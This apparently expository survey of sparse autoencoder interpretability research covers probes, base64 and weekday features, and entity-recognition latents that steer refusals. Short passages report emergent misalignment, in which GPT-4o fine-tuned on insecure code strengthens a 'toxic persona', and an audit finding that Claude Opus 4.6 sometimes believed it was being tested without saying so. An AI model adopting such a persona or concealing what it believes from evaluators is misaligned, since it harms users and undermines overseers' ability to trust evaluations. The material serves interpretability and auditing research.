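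In both cases the researchers later found the same fault using ordinary logistic regression, for example by running the classifier over other text and seeing that punctuation activated it most. But they had already noticed each fault through a latent, so although the probes contained the clue, we can't tell whether anyone would have noticed it from the probes alone. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent also agreed with the corrected labels much more often than the ordinary probe did. This makes sense because the probe had learned from the bad labels, while the SAE was trained without them.

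The claim that SAEs can discover unknown concepts is also smaller than the one that made them popular. In an exchange with Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, a defender of the Google DeepMind results described the original hope as finding unknown concepts, representing them crisply and, ideally, decomposing the model completely. On this view, the negative results count against the more ambitious parts of that hope, but not against finding unknown concepts. Marks disagreed that probing with a few latents is a good test of crisp representation.

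Peng and colleagues' argument doesn't cover a further limit. Testing a hypothesis can expose a misleading latent, but it can't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no latent. A researcher who searches the list of latents and finds nothing can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it. An SAE is therefore a good source of leads, but failing to find a concept with one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

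The two sides now hold similar views. Google DeepMind calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Its examples of SAE discoveries include implicit planning and latents for whether a model knows facts about an entity. In the 2026 version of the defence, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Peng and colleagues concede only that SAEs "may be" less effective on known concepts. The two sides still disagree about how valuable discovery is, which depends on what SAEs have discovered.

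### Three latents for base64

Base64 represents any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. For the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, an SAE with 512 latents had one latent for such strings, while an SAE with 4,096 latents had three.

The three latents respond to different things, although they at first seemed to duplicate each other. One responds mostly to letters in base64 strings and another mostly to digits. The third was harder to explain because its tokens had nothing obvious in common that set them apart. The researchers eventually found that it responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text (ordinary English characters) rather than images or other data.

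Base64 looks like gibberish to a person whether or not it encodes ASCII text, but a model could distinguish the two cases by which characters appear in each position. Base64 writes every three bytes, or 24 bits, as four characters of 6 bits each. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0. Those three zeros fall in the first, second and third characters of the group, and each one halves the number of characters that can appear in that position. The first character must be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f, as in "VGhl", the encoding of "The".

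In random data, one group out of eight meets all three conditions, and five groups in a row meet them only about once in 33,000. So a few dozen characters are enough to distinguish encoded text from random data. This distinction helps predict the next token, so the model could learn it during training.

The SAE grouped these strings under one latent, but a person had to think of decoding them to find out why. The explanation is easy to confirm because anyone can check whether a string decodes to ASCII. This is strong evidence about what activates the latent, but not about how much the model relies on it.

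A probe could almost certainly have learned the same distinction, since a short program can correctly label any number of base64 strings. But nobody had a reason to write that program until the latent existed. Neurons were a poor alternative in this model because the typical neuron was uninterpretable, and Bricken and colleagues found none that matched the base64 latent they studied most closely. This may be different in larger models.

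### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, used SAEs to look for features that no single latent could represent because they need two or more dimensions, such as a circle of the days of the week on which Monday comes after Sunday.

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a unit circle with Monday at angle 0, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The two coordinates aren't independent features, because each restricts the other. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78. Engels and colleagues defined measures of this kind of dependence to rank possible features.

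An ordinary SAE splits such a circle into separate latents. Suppose a latent points towards Monday and has a bias of −0.7. Its activation for Monday is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For Tuesday and Sunday, the value is 0.62 − 0.7, which is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The ReLU also zeroes the other days, whose values are even lower. The latent therefore responds only to Monday, and seven such latents can cover the week. Each one is easy to interpret, but a list of latents doesn't show that together they form a circle.

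The researchers therefore grouped the latents of a GPT-2 Small SAE by how similar their directions were. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from those latents alone and plotted the result along its main axes of variation. One plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months.

Finding the groups required no labelled text, but people supplied the idea of looking for multidimensional features, the grouping method, and the judgement that a ring of points was interesting. The idea was not entirely new, because researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as the days of the week do.

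To test whether a model uses the circle, Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 Small could hardly answer any, so they used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B instead. They trained a probe to find the circle in each of these models, moved the activation to another day's position on it, and found that the answer tended to change accordingly. The causal evidence therefore comes from different models, whose circles were found with a supervised probe. It supports the general idea that language models use circular representations, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 Small uses its own circle.

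Anyone who suspected the circle could have found it from the start with a probe, by averaging the activations for each day and plotting the seven points. That takes far less work than training an SAE, and Engels and colleagues used a similar method once they knew what to look for. Reading individual neurons would have been less direct. A circle in the residual stream spans a plane, and many neurons may write to it, so someone would have had to group the neurons as the researchers grouped the latents.

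### A persona in GPT-4o

The clearest case in a large model comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to investigate the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. In this already known problem, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

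They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, passed both sets of activations through one SAE, and looked for the latents whose average activation had increased most after fine-tuning. This gives only correlations, so they tested the leading candidates by steering. They added a latent's direction to the original model to see whether it could cause misaligned answers, and subtracted it from a fine-tuned model to see whether that could reduce them.

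One latent stood out in both tests. The passages that activated it most were largely quotations from morally dubious characters, such as villains and war criminals, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a character the model had already learned from its original training text. In models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, the latent became more active when as little as 5% of the data was bad, before the usual tests detected any misalignment.

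The concept was only partly unknown here. The researchers knew which models were misaligned and could score misaligned answers, but they could not explain the misalignment. The SAE gave them a shortlist of candidate features with readable examples. Steering then provided better causal evidence than there is for either the base64 or the GPT-2 weekday finding.

Much of this would have been possible without an SAE. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took the difference between an open model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting direction could also cause or reduce misalignment. But an average difference gives only one direction, which may mix several concepts and comes without a description. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAE latents can separate and rank several features where an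 ordinary classifier finds one coarse feature. One could interpret the average direction by measuring it across a large body of text, and might well find the same villains, but it would be harder to discover that the model had several distinct personas.

The same search could also use neurons, by measuring which ones become more active after fine-tuning, reading the passages that activate them most, and steering the model with those neurons. The procedure requires only a list of units with readable examples, which need not come from an SAE.

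### Other ways to find unnamed concepts

For discovering concepts, neurons are a fairer comparison to SAEs than probes are, because neurons and SAEs both need no labels. How useful neurons are for this depends on how many of them people can interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early results were discouraging because the models were small and the tools were poor. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function.

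The essay is informal, and the figure depends on how much weak activations count and on what qualifies as one job. One neuron, for example, came to respond to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as reasonable growth from a single starting point, while a stricter reader might call the neuron polysemantic. If the estimate is even roughly right, the base64 case is unrepresentative of current models, where searching the neurons first would take far fewer resources than training an SAE.

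Newer methods also do without a fixed list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found from the descriptions that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They checked their findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

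They also used a more demanding test of discovery than a collection of successful cases. In an auditing benchmark, an AI agent investigates a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, so the researchers know the right answer. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines. A test like this could also compare SAE latents with neurons by giving investigators one or the other and counting how often they find the planted problem.

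## A feature for whether the model recognises an entity

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer containing made-up facts. Questions about obscure people, films or places often cause this, because the model can produce a plausible answer without any information about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for an internal sign of whether the model recognises a name. Google DeepMind cites their result, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, among other discoveries in favour of SAEs.

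Researchers picked out two latents in Gemma 2 2B. The known-entity latent is active mainly on names the model can recall facts about, and the unknown-entity latent mainly on names it can't.

### Sorting entities by what the model can recall

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model to complete sentences about each one, covering facts such as a player's birthplace, a film's director, a city's country or a song's artist. One sentence began "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They then compared the completions with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

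The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped entities with exactly one right answer, which could easily be a lucky guess, since a model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name. They accept that some labels are still wrong, because a model can guess right twice or fail on the facts they chose. The labels are also specific to one model, so a song unknown to Gemma 2 2B may be known to a larger model.

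Half of the entities served for choosing latents, a tenth for settings such as the strength of steering, and the rest for testing.

### From firing rates to two latents

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name and passed it through a public SAE for that layer. These are JumpReLU SAEs, so it is always clear whether a latent is active. If $f^{known}$ is the share of known entities on which a latent is active, and $f^{unknown}$ the share of unknown ones, its separation scores are

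$$s^{known} = f^{known} - f^{unknown}, \qquad s^{unknown} = f^{unknown} - f^{known}$$

The score is 1 if the latent is active on every entity in one group and none in the other, and 0 if it is active on the same fraction of both. A latent with score $s$, used as a yes-or-no detector, would have an average accuracy of $(1+s)/2$ over the two groups, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to 70%.

A latent for unknown athletes would score well on players but be useless for songs. To find latents that work for every type of entity, the researchers calculated the score separately for each type $t$, took the lowest of the four, and chose the latent for which this lowest score was highest:

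$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_{l,j}\; \min_t\; s^{unknown,\,t}_{l,j}$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $j$ the latent's number. The known-entity latent comes from the same formula with $s^{known}$.

The following firing rates are invented to show how the rule works:

| Type | Latent A, unknown | Latent A, known | Score of A | Latent B, unknown | Latent B, known | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
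| Players | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Films | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Cities | 20% | 15% | 0.05 | 45% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Songs | 55% | 10% | 0.45 | 55% | 15% | 0.40 |

Latent A has the higher average score, 0.475 against 0.4125, and detects unknown players very well. But its lowest score is 0.05, because it barely separates known cities from unknown ones. Latent B's lowest score is 0.35, so the rule selects B.

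The researchers also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since such a latent couldn't be specific to names.

### What activates the two latents

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. When each latent was scored by its worst result across the four entity types, the best score in each layer also rose towards the middle of the model, so the latents that work across all four types are not in the earliest layers. The chosen known-entity latent is in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent is in layer 15.

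In the paper's examples, "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known-entity latent, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown-entity latent. The latents also seem to work for names outside the four types, such as companies, landmarks and invented places.

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues ran 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. They also repeated the search for latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

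| Share of the songs that activate the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity latent failed to activate on nearly half of the songs. Some titles may have been familiar because songwriters reuse titles and ordinary phrases. Absorption could also cause these gaps, if narrower latents activate in its place for certain kinds of name. We can't tell from the activation rates alone which explanation is right.

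Another worry is that the latents may only track how predictable a name is. A model can predict "Men" after "12 Angry", but it has no such cue for "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text by comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the current token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, so they concluded that predictability can't explain the latents' behaviour.

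This test is weaker than it looks, because a latent that is rarely active can't have a high correlation with anything that varies across all tokens. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share $q$ of tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in average probability between tokens with the latent on and off, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probability. The known-entity latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, which makes the square root about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Real activations vary in size, so this is only a rough guide. A comparison of known and unknown entities whose names are equally predictable would settle the matter better.

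### Steering the model towards refusal

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines a question because it lacks the information, which Ferrando and colleagues call knowledge refusal. They tested whether the latents affect this by adding a latent's decoder direction $d_j$ to the residual stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$$

They made this change at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. They then asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases typical of refusals.

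Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of them, for every type of entity. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

An edit this large might cause refusals whatever its direction, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They report those refusal rates only in a chart. Their sample answers show how rough the method is. The unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it called Barnhorst a soccer player, and from about 700 many answers contained stray characters.

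The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model permanently by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. They subtracted from each row the part that points along $d$. If $d$ = (0.6, 0.8) and a row is (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so the edited row is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This is perpendicular to $d$, so the row can no longer write in that direction. The edited model refused far less often. However, the researchers used random latents as a control for steering but not for this edit, so it is unclear how much refusals would fall if they removed a different direction.

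The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the unknown-entity latent increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but steering with the known-entity latent didn't reduce them.

The SAEs for Gemma were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to refuse anything. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training connected refusal to a representation already in the base model.

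### Attention to the name

Earlier research had described how models recall a fact about an entity. Attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, and heads in later layers move facts from there to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2. When the entity is the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the fact-moving heads, in layer 18, promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

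These later heads attend more to the name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it.

The researchers compared these changes with those from ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons for each Gemma model, and in seven of ten for Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than the random latent in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. A different unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine of ten.

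This suggests how the latents could affect more than refusals, since the heads can't retrieve facts about a name they don't attend to. The latents had a smaller effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering only slightly changed the balance between "yes" and "no".

### A separate latent for uncertainty

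The same paper describes another latent that people sometimes confuse with these two. Ferrando and colleagues found it in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers. They looked at a token just before the answer rather than at the name, left out refusals, and compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong.

For each latent they calculated a t-statistic, the difference between its average activations in the two groups, scaled by how much the activations vary. They again chose the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest. This time they left out players, because the model refused almost every question about them.

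The chosen latent had an AUC of 0.732 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent a general lack of available information, whereas the entity latents respond to particular names. A model may recognise a film and still get its release date wrong, so neither kind of latent can replace the other.

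### How much of the discovery was unsupervised?

The search for these latents used labels from the start, although the SAEs were trained without them. The researchers started with the idea of entity recognition, tested the model on tens of thousands of entities, and ranked the latents in every layer by how well they matched the results. This is close to sparse probing with $k = 1$, using latents instead of neurons. The SAE provided the candidates, and the researchers found the entity latents through this ranking rather than by reading through them all.

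Choosing the best of so many candidates can also favour one that scored well by chance, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) later measured the same latents on 800 entities from the test split. The known-entity latent had an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent had an AUC of 0.745.

An ordinary probe had already detected the property. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of a name to predict what share of questions about that entity a model would answer correctly. Across six models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the real accuracy, including 0.60 for GPT-2 XL. The number of visits to the entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.32 or less, so the probes detected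 more than how famous an entity was. When the researchers trained LLaMA 2 further on the Wikipedia articles of certain entities, the probe's scores for those entities rose.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, repeated the search in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a logistic regression probe and 0.859 for the difference between the two groups' average activations. The confidence intervals of the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the regression probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap widely, so the latent may be as good a detector, but the results don't suggest that it is better. Vicentino concludes that the latent's advantage is that people can interpret it.

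A probe probably wouldn't have found the same direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. They built one detector from differences in activations and another from the model's output vocabulary. Both separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.11. When many directions can detect a property, a good detection score doesn't identify the one the model uses.

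Here too, the signal appeared in a neuron as well as a latent. Galeone and colleagues found a latent in layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, and a single MLP neuron in layer 15 that distinguished invented from real entities with 88% accuracy. Names like "Norlandia" look invented, so this task is easier than recognising an obscure but real film.

Three of the four researchers who found the entity latents have since moved to linear probes, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The team had a language model with web search label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not, then trained the probes on those labels. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their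 meanings differ.

### A related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used units from a cross-layer transcoder to find a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It doesn't recognise that name, and its response was an apology that it couldn't find a record of such a person. The researchers then traced which units had contributed to the apology.

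The circuit appears to produce a refusal by default. A group of "can't answer" units receives input from units that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Units for unfamiliar names add to this input. When the question is about Michael Jordan, units for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer units on the Batkin question made the model name a sport more or less at random.

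This arrangement could explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity units were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name seems to have stopped the model from refusing, even though it lacked the fact it needed to answer.

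The results support Ferrando and colleagues' general idea, but the details differ. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent could produce refusals almost every time, while the known-entity latent had little effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the known-answer units worked well, but activating the unfamiliar-name units wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The Anthropic researchers also had to make large changes relative to the units' normal activations, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

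An informal experiment with transcoders for the base version of Gemma 2 2B gives less support for a compact circuit. The experimenter took 4,697 units that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and activated them on the Batkin prompt. Activating them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. Many of these units presumably represent Jordan or basketball rather than recognition, so the result may only show that one can copy a fact from one prompt to another.

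The experimenter also looked for a shared recognition signal. In total, 106 units were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented people. Ablating them had less effect than ablating 535 random units. In similar tests in Arabic, steering for Jordan worked at normal strength but broke down at double strength, while steering for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength. The Eiffel Tower steering also pushed the model towards Dubai, a wrong answer it already preferred in Arabic. Three pairs of names are too few to show that recognition is more fragile in Arabic, but the Dubai answer is a reminder that a model can treat a name as familiar and still be wrong about it.

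### The latents at their normal strength

A direction can change behaviour under heavy steering even if the model hardly relies on it at its normal values. Che and Li tested whether this was true of the two published latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They first calculated how far steering pushes the unknown-entity latent. The dot product of the latent's encoder and decoder directions is about 0.2825, so adding $\alpha d_j$ raises its value by about $0.2825\alpha$. The lowest published strength, $\alpha$ = 400, adds 113. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's value without steering had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Steering at this strength would raise a median value to 117.8, almost four times that maximum.

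Steering at that strength still raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer, from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searched for typical phrases, would have put the steered figure at 92%, so part of the reported effect came from the scoring.

They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name, on another 400 questions:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Questions declined |
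|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (about the 95th percentile) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value under steering) | 49.0% |

The increase at the natural value is too small to distinguish from zero. Even the extreme value produces an increase of 12 points, about a quarter of the 46 points from the full method. The full method also edits the tokens after the name, which are close to where the model begins its answer, so most of its effect probably comes from those edits.

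In another test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined to answer 30.4% of the known-entity questions and 58.1% of the unknown-entity questions, a gap of 27.7 points. They then copied the unknown-entity latent's value from each unknown-entity question into its known-entity partner. Refusals rose by 3.4 points, or 12% of the gap. Copying in the opposite direction closed 7% of the gap. For the known-entity latent, the same two tests closed 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few pairs the true shares could be much larger. The 20% figure, for example, could be as high as 39%.

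The negative result is evidence against the latents more than against the idea that the model represents whether it recognises an entity. Che and Li also tried a dense direction, the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities at the same layer and token. Replacing the value along this direction in questions about unknown entities with the value from questions about known ones closed 61% of the gap. Finding the direction requires labels but no SAE, and at natural values it had a much larger effect on refusals than either latent.

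The reverse edit, which copies the direction's value from unknown questions into known ones, reproduced only 27% of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same edit reproduced 89% of the gap, but copying the value from known questions into unknown ones closed only 7%. Llama may have other sources of the same information that compensate when one direction changes.

Che and Li also used pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model answered 11.2 percentage points more questions correctly with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. The vector at that token therefore contained the information that improved the answers, but this latent's value alone did not provide it.

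These tests don't overturn everything in the original paper. The comparisons of attention with random latents used a strength of 100 in Gemma, which would raise the unknown-entity latent from 4.8 to about 33, just beyond its natural range. Removing the direction from every weight matrix also affects all layers and tokens, so it could reduce refusals even if the latent matters little at the name itself. But there is now little support for the claim that the model normally uses these two latents to decide whether to refuse.

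### Attempts to reduce hallucination

The latents might be useful for making a model decline questions about unknown entities while still answering others. Steering the model towards refusal on every question can't do this, and more selective attempts have had mixed results.

Galeone and colleagues amplified their layer 22 latent by up to 50 times, but the number of refusals didn't change. They also built a direction from differences in activations, which detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more answers. They had more success with a direction taken from the output vocabulary that promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", which they rotated by 15 degrees towards a refusal direction. This raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real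 questions.

It is hard to say how much the rotation helped, because on this test Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction with no steering but not with the unrotated direction. On an easier set of 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also report that steering with directions from a sparse decomposition can, with little disruption, change how models respond to unknown entities.

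Vicentino found that steering with the single best latent in Qwen3.6-27B had no effect on refusals. Ablating 200 latents at once had a much larger effect than ablating random sets of the same size. But wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero, as judged by a language model. The starting accuracy of 8% is strangely low for supposedly known entities, so the labels or the questions may be at fault. Even so, the answers got worse, and the usual comparison with random latents would, on its own, have counted the ablation as a success.

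## From the entity feature to neurons in GPT-2 Small

Ferrando and colleagues found their two latents with an SAE for every layer and tens of thousands of labelled entities. In *Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, another researcher borrowed only the idea of a feature for recognising names. If language models have such a feature, GPT-2 Small may have neurons that do a similar job. Anyone who understood how the model computes those neurons' activations could then work out from the weights which names activate them.

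The researcher is probably Alex Gibson, whose paper *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* applies similar methods to the same layer. The search used no SAE and almost no text. *Localising recognition*, a revised version of the post, describes some of the steps in more detail.

### A neuron from a handful of phrases

The researcher tested GPT-2 Small on known and made-up word pairs and noticed a few first-layer neurons that responded to the known ones. The post focuses on one of them, neuron 2946, whose activation is around +2.0 on many known two-token names and close to zero on unknown ones, although it misses some known names.

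In a comment under the post, the researcher recalls looking at fewer than five examples before settling on this neuron, and admits to having "kinda cheated" by then checking it on Neuronpedia. The passages there suggest some preference for American topics, but those further down include a wide variety of other names. The researcher wasn't worried about the neuron being polysemantic, because they planned to isolate the part of its input that depends on recognition and ignore the rest.

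The revised post replaces this informal search with a rule. It uses five known phrases ("George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force") and five unknown ones ("Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing" and "Bottle Loop"). It uses three of each kind to select neurons and the other two to check them. The rule keeps a neuron if its activation is above 0 on every known phrase and below 0.05 on every unknown one. Neuron 2946 was the only first-layer neuron that passed.

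Chance could produce a result like this. A neuron that has nothing to do with recognition and is positive on a random half of all phrases would pass on all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If all 3,072 neurons in the layer were like this, about three would pass by luck. If they were positive on only a fifth of phrases, the expected number would be about 0.3. The high activation makes luck less likely, since the researcher notes that very few first-layer neurons reach +2.0 on most inputs. But the main evidence was supposed to come later, from using the neuron to find known phrases that hadn't been used to choose it.

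"Known" also has a different meaning for the ten phrases. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model could recall at least two facts about it. "Hot dog" and "real estate" aren't named entities, and the researcher didn't test GPT-2 Small's recall of facts. Neuron 2946 may therefore detect that two tokens form a familiar phrase, which a model could do without knowing anything about what the phrase refers to.

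### How the first layer combines two tokens

Before a first-layer neuron can respond to "Hong Kong", an attention head has to bring information about "Hong" to the token "Kong".

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a companion post, sorts the layer's 12 heads by where they attend. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.7 is head 7 of the first layer.

- Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 attend mainly to the last five tokens or so.
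- Heads 0.1 and 0.5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, including the token itself.
- Six heads spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with less on the more distant ones.
- The role of head 0.11 is unclear.

Only the three heads in the first group are well placed to detect a pair. Of these, head 0.7 had the largest effect on neuron 2946, raising its input considerably on known phrases and lowering it on unknown ones. This may be because head 0.7 attends almost entirely from "b" to "a" on a known pair "a b", but spreads its attention over about five tokens on an unknown pair.

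#### The attention score

Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the two tokens' rows in the embedding table, each with 768 numbers. The head's query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ each reduce a row to 64 numbers, and the score for attending from "b" to "a" is the dot product of the results:

$$s(b,a) = (e_b W_Q)\cdot(e_a W_K) = e_b\,W_Q W_K^{\top} e_a^{\top}$$

Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives the matrix $W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top}$, which the posts call EQKE after its four parts. It has one entry for every pair of tokens.

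The real score also depends on position, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. If "b" is at position $n$ and "a" at position $i$, the product becomes

$$(e_b + p_n)\,W_Q W_K^{\top}(e_a + p_i)^{\top}$$

This expands into four terms, and EQKE is the only one that involves both tokens. The position terms give head 0.7 its preference for nearby tokens. The formula above omits bias terms and the division by 8 that GPT-2 applies before the softmax.

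Layer normalisation is harder to leave out. It divides the sum of the token and position vectors by the sum's length, so the two no longer contribute separately. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, explains why this does little harm in GPT-2. The position vectors have similar lengths after the first 100 positions or so, and they are almost perpendicular to the token vectors. If $C$ is their typical length, Pythagoras gives

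$$|e_a + p_i| \approx \sqrt{|e_a|^2 + C^2}$$

which depends on the token but not on its position. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that a somewhat more careful approximation typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong tokens. In the paper version, that measurement covers the six heads with wide attention and not head 0.7.

Most known pairs seemed to score about 4.0 above average. If the softmax uses the same scale, a token with that score gets $e^4$, or about 55 times, the weight of an average one. Among five tokens whose positions contribute equally to their scores, it would receive 55/(55 + 4), or 93%, of the attention if the other four were average. If all five were average, each would get 20%.

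#### The neuron's input

Neuron 2946 reads the residual stream after the attention heads have added their outputs. Let $w$ be its input weights, and let $M_h$ be the product of head $h$'s value and output matrices, which turns an attended token's vector into what the head writes. If head 0.7 gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to "a", the part of the neuron's input that matters here is

$$u(a,b) \approx e_b w + e_b M_1 w + \alpha\, e_a M_7 w$$

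The first term is the direct path from the embedding of "b" to the neuron. The second comes from head 0.1, which mostly copies information about "b" and so effectively adds to the direct path. The revised post treats head 0.5 the same way. The third term is the only one that carries information about "a".

We can write this more simply as $u \approx D(b) + \alpha T(a)$, where $D(b)$ contains everything that depends on the second token and $T(a)$ is the first token's contribution through head 0.7. The approximation leaves out the position vectors, the biases, the second layer normalisation, the other heads, and whatever head 0.7 picks up from tokens other than "a".

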